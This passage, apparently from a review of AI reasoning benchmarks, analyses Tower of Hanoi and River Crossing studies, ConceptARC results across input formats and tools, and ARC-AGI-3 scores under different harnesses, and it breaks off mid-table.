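Not every model showed this early collapse. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size Apple had used for three pairs. With a four-person boat, it solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, which take about 200 crossings. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

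The large puzzles are easy because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, a pair at a time, so that no actor is ever without their own agent. With five pairs and a boat that holds three people, there are few valid solutions and no such simple routine. A long solution is therefore not always hard to find, and a 2025 model could make 200 correct moves in a row when the pattern was simple enough.

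### Answering with a program

Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, while listing every move would have taken over 300,000. Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable percentages.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, made a more systematic comparison. They gave DeepSeek-V3, R1 and two versions of Qwen 3, one with thinking and one without, five attempts each at every size. These are the successes out of 20 for the four models together:

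| How the model answers | 3 disks | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9, 11 or 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the moves in one response | 20 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Lists the moves over up to five responses, with notes | 20 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Writes a program and works through it itself | 20 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Writes a program that Python runs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the model expressed its solution as code in both, and the main difference was whether the model or Python carried it out. The models could write a correct procedure for 13 disks but could not reliably follow one for nine disks. This refutes the view that they failed because they did not know how to solve the puzzle. It supports another of Apple's findings, that models could not carry out a long procedure even when they were given it.

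Programs did not help on every puzzle. None of the four models solved Checker Jumping with three or more checkers of each colour, even with Python. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that language models still cannot solve some reasoning tasks. In Blocks World, R1's programs succeeded in all five attempts at every size, while V3's succeeded in only one of five at every size. The scores did not change with size because a correct program works for any number of blocks.

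This study reports four successes out of five for R1 on River Crossing puzzles with 7 to 13 pairs, and reports using Apple's boat sizes. Those puzzles have no solution with those boats, so either the boats were larger or the scoring was wrong. The Tower of Hanoi results are easier to trust because they agree with Lawsen's and a correct program for the puzzle is only a few lines long.

### One move at a time

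In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without thinking, failed on smaller puzzles when they moved one disk per tool call and saw the position after every move than when they listed the whole solution at once. Seeing the position should have helped if models fail because they lose track of the disks. The software also blocked illegal moves, and the prompt included all earlier moves, but the models often went round in loops. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact puzzle sizes at which the models fail are uncertain.

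Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, also asked for one move per call and got the opposite result. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a single error. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small one without trained reasoning. Their harness differed from Su's in several ways:

- Every prompt contained a strategy for choosing the next move.
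- The model saw only the current position and the previous move, without the rest of the history.
- The harness discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format.
- For each move, it collected answers until one had three more votes than any other.

If *p* is the chance that a single answer is right and all wrong answers agree, the chance that the right move gets *k* votes ahead first is

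1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 99.9% and *k* = 3, voting reduces the error rate per move from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. If errors were independent, a run of a million moves would then have a 99.9% chance of being entirely correct. They were not fully independent, because the same moves tended to produce long or badly formatted answers repeatedly, and such answers were more likely to be wrong. The harness therefore discarded them.

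Before adding votes, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rate on single moves and found that it hardly changed as the number of disks grew. So when a model has a strategy and a short, correct description of the position, each move is no harder in a larger puzzle. The strategy was not new to the models, which suggest it more often than any other. The rising error rate in Apple's tests therefore probably comes from the difficulty of keeping track of a long solution. But the experiment changed several things at once, and the flawless result is due to the harness as much as to GPT-4.1 mini.

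### Understanding, recall and execution

Shojaee and colleagues reject the use of tools because they want to test reasoning. They compare their test to a maths exam on which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. The solution programs are probably in the models' training data, so a correct program may be a memorized textbook solution. They also argue that a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps is unlikely to write complex software correctly.

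Apple's critics think that copying out thousands of moves tests patience and accuracy more than reasoning. Lawsen notes that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes only a trivial decision. The comparison with a maths exam also supports Apple's case less than it seems to, because a teacher gives credit for a correct method with a slip near the end, while Apple's scoring gave none.

Listing the moves does not rule out recall either. Su and colleagues suggest that models may reproduce solutions they have seen, and Shojaee and colleagues themselves think River Crossing was harder for their models because examples of it are rarer on the web. A program is better evidence of understanding when the model has to develop it. Khan and colleagues describe such a case in River Crossing, with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty rule and submitted its invalid output.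 o4-mini also started with a faulty rule, but it simulated the crossings, found the error and switched to a method that worked. This is a single comparison, but both models had access to Python, so that access alone cannot explain the difference between them.

Both sides can accept that the models knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably carry out a long solution. They disagree about whether "reasoning" includes carrying it out. Writing a program is the better test of whether a model can solve the puzzle, but failing to list the moves still matters, whatever the cause, to anyone who needs a model to follow a long procedure without software to run or check it. GPT-4 had a similar problem with shuffled alphabets until it could run code.

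These results all come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer work makes execution easier to isolate. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy, forbids tools, and asks for the position after every move, which shows whether a model chose a wrong move or misrecorded the result of a correct one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled disk labels, so a memorised list of moves is useless. It asks for only the first 30 moves, so output limits don't affect the results.

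*The Deterministic Horizon* reports that leading models still lose accuracy on tasks that need an exact chain of steps once the chain passes roughly 19 to 31 steps, and recommends handing such tasks to tools. That range covers several kinds of task and can't be converted into a number of disks, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet already made about 100 correct moves in 2025. Apple's threshold of seven to nine disks also doesn't show where a current model would fail.

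## ConceptARC: changing input format, reasoning effort and Python access separately

Many of the comparisons so far changed several test conditions at once. Beger and colleagues separately varied whether the model received a puzzle as text or as an image, how long it could reason, and whether it could run Python. For OpenAI's o3, longer reasoning raised the score with text, and Python raised it with images. The models also had to state the rule behind each answer. When o3 received puzzles as text, the rule it stated for more than a quarter of its correct grids was not the one the puzzle's designers intended.

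### The puzzles and the settings

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell created ConceptARC by writing ten ARC-style puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "move to boundary" (*The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 2023). The puzzles for each concept look quite different from one another, so a solver that gets most of them right probably has a general grasp of the concept. Each puzzle has three test grids, and Beger and colleagues count each of the 480 test grids as a separate task.

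They tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had one attempt per task. They ran o3 at low and medium effort and gave the other two models 16,000 tokens for reasoning, to approximate o3's medium setting. In the text version, the model read the grids as integers. In the image version, it saw one picture of the examples and another of the test grid. It had to write its answer in digits either way. An appendix adds OpenAI's smaller model o4-mini. The scores were:

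| Model and effort | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low | 68.3% | 67.9% | 6.5% | 18.2% |
| o3, medium | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini, low | 52.1% | 57.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini, medium | 70.8% | 77.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% |

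People, who saw coloured grids, got 73% right on their first guess.

Input format affected scores the most. Without Python, every model scored below 10% on images, and o3 at medium effort scored more than 71 points lower than it did on text.

More reasoning effort raised o3's score on text by about 8 points, with or without Python. On images, it added 11 points with Python and almost none without. o4-mini's gain on images was also larger with Python (18 points) than without (4 points). Longer reasoning therefore seems to help with images mainly when the model can read the grid accurately.

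Python access made little difference to o3's scores on text. At medium effort, its score fell by 1.5 points (seven of 480 tasks), which could easily be chance. Claude and Gemini each lost more than five points, while o4-mini gained between five and seven. On images, Python added 12 points to o3's score at low effort and 24 at medium effort.

A single figure for the effect of tools would hide these differences. Across its four comparisons, o3 gained an average of 8.4 points, which is far too high for text and too low for images. An average over models would also mislead, because Python access added 24 points for o3 on images but less than two for Claude and Gemini.

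Python did not help o3 on text, although writing programs raised scores so much on ARC. A difference in setup may explain part of this. The most successful ARC harnesses tested many candidate programs and repaired or replaced the ones that failed, while here the model was simply allowed to use Python. A reasoning model can also check a rule against small example grids in its chain of thought, so running code helps it less.

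### How Python helps a model read an image

Beger and colleagues think that Python helped with images because it gave the model access to computer-vision libraries. A program can find the lines between cells, read the colour at the centre of each cell, and look up the matching number. Once it knows the size of the grid, the core of such a program could be as short as this:

```
for r in range(rows):
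    for c in range(columns):
        pixel = image[int((r + 0.5) * cell_height),
                      int((c + 0.5) * cell_width)]
        grid[r][c] = nearest_colour(pixel)
```

The result is the same array of integers that the text version provides. In this account, Python helps the model read the puzzle, but the model still has to find the rule itself. This would explain why Python added so little when the model already had the integers.

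The recovery often failed, since o3 with Python still scored 46 points lower on images than on text. Beger and colleagues inspected the answers from this setting and found visual errors in 49% of o3's tasks, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Typical errors were a misjudged grid size, an object slightly out of place, or a colour matched to the wrong number. The researchers did not establish why Claude and Gemini gained so little from Python. The companies' Python tools may differ, or OpenAI's models may be better at using code on images.

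*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), a study of ARC tasks, separated finding the rule from applying it. Final scores were 3.2 points higher on average when models derived the rule from images instead of text. But scores fell by 15 points when models applied a rule using images instead of text. Images may therefore work reasonably well for spotting a pattern but poorly for writing out every cell.

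### Right grids in the wrong format

The scores in the table count an answer only if it is in the requested format. Models sometimes put brackets around the rows or separated them with commas or slashes. Beger and colleagues went through these answers and recalculated the scores, accepting any grid whose content was correct:

| Model, text input | Strict | Any format |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 72.5% |
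| Claude Sonnet 4, with Python | 55.0% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| o4-mini, low effort | 52.1% | 59.6% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 70.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o, with Python | 8.3% | 13.1% |

The paper concludes that the answer format has no large effect on the overall results. This holds for the comparison between text and images, because no image score changed, but the format does affect smaller comparisons. When correct answers in the wrong format are counted, Claude overtakes Gemini and comes within a point of the human score. Claude's loss from Python grows from 5 points to 13, whereas GPT-4o's shrinks from 6 to 1.5. About a quarter of o4-mini's apparent gain from more effort disappears, because it got the format wrong more often at low effort.

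In a few cases with image input, models described the grid in words, and Beger and colleagues marked these answers wrong. The instructions were partly responsible, because they allowed models to "describe the final grid through natural language using the indices" of the colours but then gave an example made up of rows of digits.

### Intended, unintended and incorrect rules

Correct grids alone do not show whether a model understood the concept, which is the difference between performance and competence. Beger and colleagues therefore had each model state its rule along with the grid, and sorted the rules by hand into three categories. An intended rule captures the concept that the puzzle was designed to test. An unintended rule also fits all the examples, but relies on something else. An incorrect rule does not fit the examples. All three can produce the right grid, as this made-up puzzle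 shows:

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test

5 5 0     5 5 0       0 7 7     0 7 7       8 8 0
0 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 0  →  ?
0 3 3     0 0 0       4 4 0     0 0 0       0 1 1
```

| Rule | Example 1 | Example 2 | Test | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the upper shape | fits | fits | right | Intended |
| Keep the largest number | fits | fits | right | Unintended |
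| Keep the shape that touches the left edge | fits | fails | right | Incorrect |

If the two shapes in the test grid swapped rows but kept their columns, with the 1s at the top right and the 8s at the bottom left, only the first rule would still give the right answer.

Some of the models' unintended rules were very similar to the one here. In a puzzle about "above and below", o3 used the rule that the colour with the larger number overwrites the other, which happened to be true in both examples. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of the stack, but Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked for all three test grids but would fail on a similar puzzle with a denser bottom shape.

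Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes for which the models gave all three kinds of rule. Claude gave the intended rule. Gemini's rule was about the numbers and fitted the examples, but its output grid was wrong. The rule from o3 did not fit the examples, yet it happened to produce the right grid.

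For text input with Python at medium effort, the correct grids came with these rules:

| Rule stated with a correct grid | o3 | Claude | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 72.7% | 80.3% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Unintended | 20.9% | 9.5% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| Incorrect | 6.3% | 9.1% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Missing or too unclear to classify | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure rises to 9% if we leave out the rules that nobody could classify. The difference would nearly disappear only if all of those unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely.

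### Rules and grids under different settings

With images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. With Python at medium effort, the figures were 40.0% against 29.2% for o3, 14.4% against 6.9% for Claude and 23.5% against 5.8% for Gemini. The published percentages also allow us to calculate how often o3 stated the intended rule in every setting, whether or not its grid was correct:

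| o3 setting | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 68% | 54% | 7% | 32% |
| Medium effort | 77% | 55% | 6% | 30% |
| Low effort, with Python | 68% | 48% | 18% | 38% |
| Medium effort, with Python | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |

With images, medium effort and no Python, o3 produced almost no correct grids, yet it stated the intended rule for three tasks in ten. Switching from text to images lowered its grid score by 46 to 71 points but its rate of intended rules by only 10 to 24 points. The grid score therefore exaggerates how much worse o3 was at abstraction when it saw images. With text, the grid score overstates o3's ability at abstraction, because o3 produced more correct grids than intended rules.

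Without Python, more reasoning effort raised o3's grid score on text by nine points but its rate of intended rules by only one. Most of the additional rules that fitted the examples were unintended. With Python, more effort raised the rate of intended rules by nine points, about as much as the grid score. Each figure comes from a single run, so this difference between having and not having Python may not appear in repeated runs.

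The ranking of the models also changes. With text input and Python access, Claude stated the intended rule about as often as o3 (57% of tasks for both), although its grid score was 20 points lower. Claude more often than o3 stated the right rule but then failed to produce the grid or produced it in the wrong format.

Pooling runs raises the figures for rules, much as pass@k does for grids. On 86% of the tasks, o3 gave the intended rule in at least one of its four text settings. At least one human participant gave it on 99% of the tasks, though each task had at least seven participants.

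### What a stated rule can show

A model might make up its stated rule after producing the grid. Beger and colleagues found that, for every model, the rule described the accompanying grid in more than 92% of cases. This makes it more likely that the rule played a part in producing the grid, but a model could find the grid in some other way and then describe it accurately. Mitchell calls such rules only a first approximation to the mechanism.

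A model may state a rule correctly and still be unable to use it. *PotARCin*, by three members of the same team, tested five models from 2026 on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Each model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a corrupted pair and work back from an output to an input. The models solved between 63% and 89% of the ordinary tasks, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. But the models also often contradicted a rule that they had correctly written as a program.

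Sorting the rules involves judgement. When four members of the team independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on 85%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. That level of agreement is good enough to support a difference as large as 27% versus 9%, but not one of two or three percentage points.

Repeated runs gave similar totals but often different answers to the same task. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, using text without Python. A model's rule fell into the same category all three times on only about 55% of these tasks. We can therefore estimate how often o3 used unintended rules, but we can't conclude that it solves a particular puzzle in a fixed way.

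The comparison with people has two further weaknesses. First, people saw colours and shapes, while the models in the text condition saw numbers. A person who had to work from rows of digits might also notice that the larger number always wins. Second, people wrote more often of squares, lines and objects, and models wrote more often of cells, rows and values, but this difference in wording also matches the input each was given. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested people on the digits. They reply that others had taken high scores on this same text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that the stated rules undermine this inference whatever people would do with digits. Their reply is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference between o3 and people comes from the format.

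The other weakness is that people explained their rule only after solving a task, so there are no rules for their wrong answers. People gave a clear intended rule for their first guess on at least 54% of tasks, close to o3's 57%, but the true figure for people could be much higher. The finding that people rely on intended concepts more often therefore applies only to correct answers.

### Why the human score is 73%

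The original study of ConceptARC reported an average human score of 91%, with scores from 83% to 97% depending on the concept. That average is 18 points higher than the one Beger and colleagues reported because the two studies used different scoring rules. Moskvichev and colleagues allowed three guesses per test grid and counted a task as solved if any of them was right. Beger and colleagues used unpublished data from the same experiment and counted only the first guess, because the models had one attempt.

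At medium effort on text, o3's single attempt scores higher than people's first guesses but well below what people score with three guesses. Comparing single attempts is fairer, but it may still understate what people can do, because participants knew they had more guesses and so had less reason to check the first one carefully. Moskvichev and colleagues found that many human errors were careless, such as a grid that was one row too large, or were near misses in which the person had clearly understood the concept. Other participants gave up and submitted a blank grid or a copy of the input.

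The human score also depends on which participants are included. Moskvichev and colleagues recruited 482 people online and excluded 67 who had failed very simple puzzles or written nonsense as explanations. The exclusions were reasonable because pretending to fail was the quickest way to finish the experiment. The remaining 415 each solved about 17 tasks in a session of about 45 minutes.

The average also hides large differences between concepts. With text input, medium reasoning effort and Python access, o3 scored 80% on counting puzzles, compared with 61% for people. On puzzles about cleaning up a noisy picture, it scored 47%, compared with 89% for people. Answers to counting puzzles are often a single row or column, whereas cleaning up requires reproducing the whole picture without the noise.

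### Replacing the numbers with symbols

Since several unintended rules relied on the numbers, Beger and colleagues tested what happens without them. They replaced each digit with a symbol, for example 0 with an exclamation mark and 1 with a question mark, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They ran each version twice at medium effort:

| Benchmark | Digits | Symbols |
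|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The puzzles are logically the same in both versions, so a solver that did not depend on the notation at all would score equally well on both. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has fitted models such as GPT-5.2 to the usual digits, and that scores on puzzles written with those digits overstate the models' general ability.

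The drop is clear, but it may have causes other than familiarity with ARC's colour code. Punctuation marks may split into tokens less regularly than digits, and models have been trained on far more tables of numbers than of punctuation, in ARC and elsewhere. Keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one stands for would help to separate familiarity with the code from the effects of unusual symbols. GPT-5.2 also kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits.

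### ConceptARC scores in 2026

Newer models, including some whose weights anyone can download, have scored higher than o3 on text input. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B solved 86.7% of the original ConceptARC tasks in a single attempt when it received the grids as text and reasoned before answering.

Mondorf and colleagues also generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids each, and had people check them all. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 63.5% on these. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so the model may have seen them in training. The researchers suspect it did, partly because they judged the new puzzles no harder. But the two sets differ in other ways. On counting puzzles, where the score fell from 91% to 33%, the new versions require the count as coloured stripes drawn over the input grid,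 while the originals usually require a separate bar.

Ten test grids per puzzle also make it easier to detect rules that produce a correct answer by luck. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the new puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. If its errors had been independent of the puzzle, it would have solved all ten on only about 1% of puzzles, so it evidently had a reliable method for some of them. For most of the others, it had a partial rule or could not apply its rule consistently, which would often not have been visible with one grid per puzzle.

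## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%

Most of the puzzles discussed so far are shown all at once. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that can take hundreds of moves, so scores also depend on what a model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that Astra's top score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with a harness that carries over only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% with one that also keeps its hidden reasoning.

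### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* tells the model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

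Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the games. In tu93, the player has to disarm turrets on the way through a maze to a goal. In g50t, the player can "rewind", which creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. Later levels need several ghosts to hold switches open. The current picture does not show where a ghost will go next, so a player who has forgotten the earlier path cannot plan.

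There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones.

### The scoring formula

The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, the median for first-time players who completed the level. If the baseline is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)², but at most 1.15.

If the baseline is 30 actions and the model takes 40, the level score is (30/40)², or about 56%. With 60 actions, it would be 25%. ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the baseline, which is 150 actions here, so a completed level always earns at least 4%.

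Later levels count for more, because the level's number is its weight. Here is a made-up game with five levels, in which the third is the one just calculated:

| Level (= weight) | Baseline | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (1.56 without the cap) |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.5625 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 |

The weighted sum is 1.00 + 2.30 + 1.69 + 1.00 = 5.99. Dividing it by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 39.9%. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of completed levels, which is 10/15, or 66.7%, here. The benchmark score is the average of all game scores.

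These are the rules in ARC Prize's current documentation. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* does not restate the formula, but it specifies that each score comes from a single run.

The scoring formula has changed once since launch. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline moved in April from the second-best person to the median, and the cap on a level's score rose from 1.0 to 1.15. When Fox and colleagues rescored the published games of Symbolica's agent with the new formula, its score rose from 36.1% to 39.0%.

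Because the ratio is squared, a model can triple its score without completing more levels by using about 42% fewer actions. The formula counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason, take notes or run programs for as long as its budget allows without losing points.

### Scores from March to July 2026

At launch in March, no leading model reached 1% on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that the best verified score at the end of June was 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8.

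Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on 9 July, and ARC Prize measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. ARC Prize only had time to test Opus 5 at high reasoning effort, not maximum. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning.

### Retained reasoning and compaction

Sol's score of 7.8% surprised OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of ARC Prize's harness.

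After each action, the harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning. Sol's context kept its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most 42 fit.

OpenAI ran the games again with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's hidden reasoning available on later turns. Compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a condensed version instead of deleting that part. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. It used less reasoning before each move because it no longer had to redo earlier reasoning.

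A player who completes the first two levels of every six-level game at the baseline pace scores 14.3%. Completing three levels gives 28.6%, and completing four gives 47.6%. In the game that OpenAI shows as an example, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol completed all six with the new settings.

OpenAI ran this test itself and does not give a separate score for each setting, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning and how much from condensing the history. OpenAI also changed the size limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens. That probably made little difference, because nearly every character of a grid is its own token in OpenAI's models.

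### Astra in the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses

Five weeks later, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize calls its own minimal interface the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's features for managing long conversations, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Deleted after each move | Kept for later moves |
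| Notes in the model's visible replies | Carried forward | Carried forward |
| Older part of a long game | Lost, unless the model's notes cover it | Condensed |

In the Standard harness, the model has to choose what information to write down for later. Astra developed a shorthand for this. In one game, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

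ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The scores and total costs on the semi-private games were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
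| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The 62.7% score comes from the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the 99.9% score comes from the Provider Adapter at high effort. At equal effort, the harnesses' scores differ by 36 to 81 points. More effort raised scores substantially in the Standard harness but barely changed them in the Provider Adapter, where they had little room to rise. In single runs, a gap as small as the one between 98.6% and 99.9% could easily be due to chance.

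The higher-scoring runs also cost less. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter. Every run in the table still cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows per run.

With a score of 99.9%, Astra almost certainly completed every level of every game, because missing only the last level of one ten-level game would lower that game's score by 18% and the average over 55 games by about a third of a percentage point. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

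### What 96.7% without reasoning means

With reasoning set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best Standard score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, concludes from this result that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning setting. That is right for this model and these games, where Astra's score depended much more on what it could still use from earlier moves than on how long it thought before each move.

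With hidden reasoning turned off, Astra could still write out a chain of thought in its visible reply before naming an action, so the row does not show that it solved the games without reasoning. The costs are consistent with visible reasoning, since the runs without hidden reasoning were the most expensive in both harnesses.

Reasoning in the visible reply might also explain why Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no hidden reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). That harness deletes hidden reasoning but carries forward the visible reply, so only reasoning written in the reply remains available later. This is a conjecture, and a second run of each setting might narrow the difference.

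The same row also complicates OpenAI's explanation for the effect of its settings. With reasoning off, the model should have no hidden reasoning to retain, yet the Provider Adapter still added 61.5 points, presumably because the model had a fuller record of the game. Astra had still been trained to reason, so the result is weak evidence of how a model without that training would do.

Constantin's title goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. Sol had scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same two settings, so those settings alone do not produce a near-perfect score. The model also mattered in the Standard harness, where Astra beat Sol by 55 points.

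### Help designed for the games

Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about ARC-AGI-3 and work the same way in any long task. Other harnesses include help designed for these games. ARC Prize treats such help as overfitting either to particular games or to this type of game. It also released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves, to show how little a score on those games can mean.

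Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the full public set. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that the text format cannot be what limits models, since Opus 4.6 could play tr87 through the same interface. It also concludes that a specially built harness is a poor measure of general ability, because it fails on games its designers have not seen. The first conclusion is well supported, at least for tr87. The second is less clear from this example, because neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games that ARC Prize names as the designers' targets, so the harness seems to have transferred to one unfamiliar game and not to another.

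A harness called Schema goes further. Fox and colleagues describe how it has the model write a program that predicts the next grid from the current grid and an action. In outline:

```
def step(grid, action):
    # the model's current theory of the game
    return predicted_grid

# does the theory reproduce every move so far?
all(step(before, action) == after
    for before, action, after in history)
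```

This is program synthesis again, with past moves in place of ARC's example pairs. Once the program reproduces the whole history, the harness can search long sequences of simulated moves for one that wins, and the model plays only that sequence. The search doesn't lower the score because simulated moves don't count as actions.

Schema reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. It gave each game up to two attempts, kept the better one, and allowed up to 3,000 actions. Fox and colleagues rescored Schema's runs with a limit of 500 actions per game and got 84.4%. Schema's announcement, as westurner quotes it in an online discussion, also gives 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same games, Sol scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings.

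In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5. Its agent, AVO, has a persistent memory and a second component that monitors for stalled progress and can suggest another strategy. NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up programs for graphics chips, and says it changed only the tools and the evaluation for ARC-AGI-3. AVO completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, 12% fewer than VISTA, a similar system that also used Opus 5.

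NVIDIA describes this as a rise from a 30% model baseline to 100%. However, the 30% is ARC Prize's score for Opus 5 on the semi-private games, while the 100% is from the public ones. The reasoning settings also differed, according to a summary of NVIDIA's post by news.baeke.info (2026). The harness surely helped a great deal, but the 70-point gap doesn't isolate its effect.

### Searching a full record with code

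PRO-LONG, the harness that Fox and colleagues built, contains much less advice about the games. It writes every action and resulting grid to a file, which the model can search with code. Its instructions are about 30 lines long, compared with about 600 in a rival harness that tells the model how to build a simulator.

The comparison that isolates the file uses ordinary coding agents with and without it. Across three models, the file added between 15.7 and 21.0 points on the public games. Fox and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 the file and added tools one at a time:

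| What GPT-5.5 could use | Score on public games |
|---|---|
| All tools, but no file | 24.0% |
| The file, read only | 23.1% |
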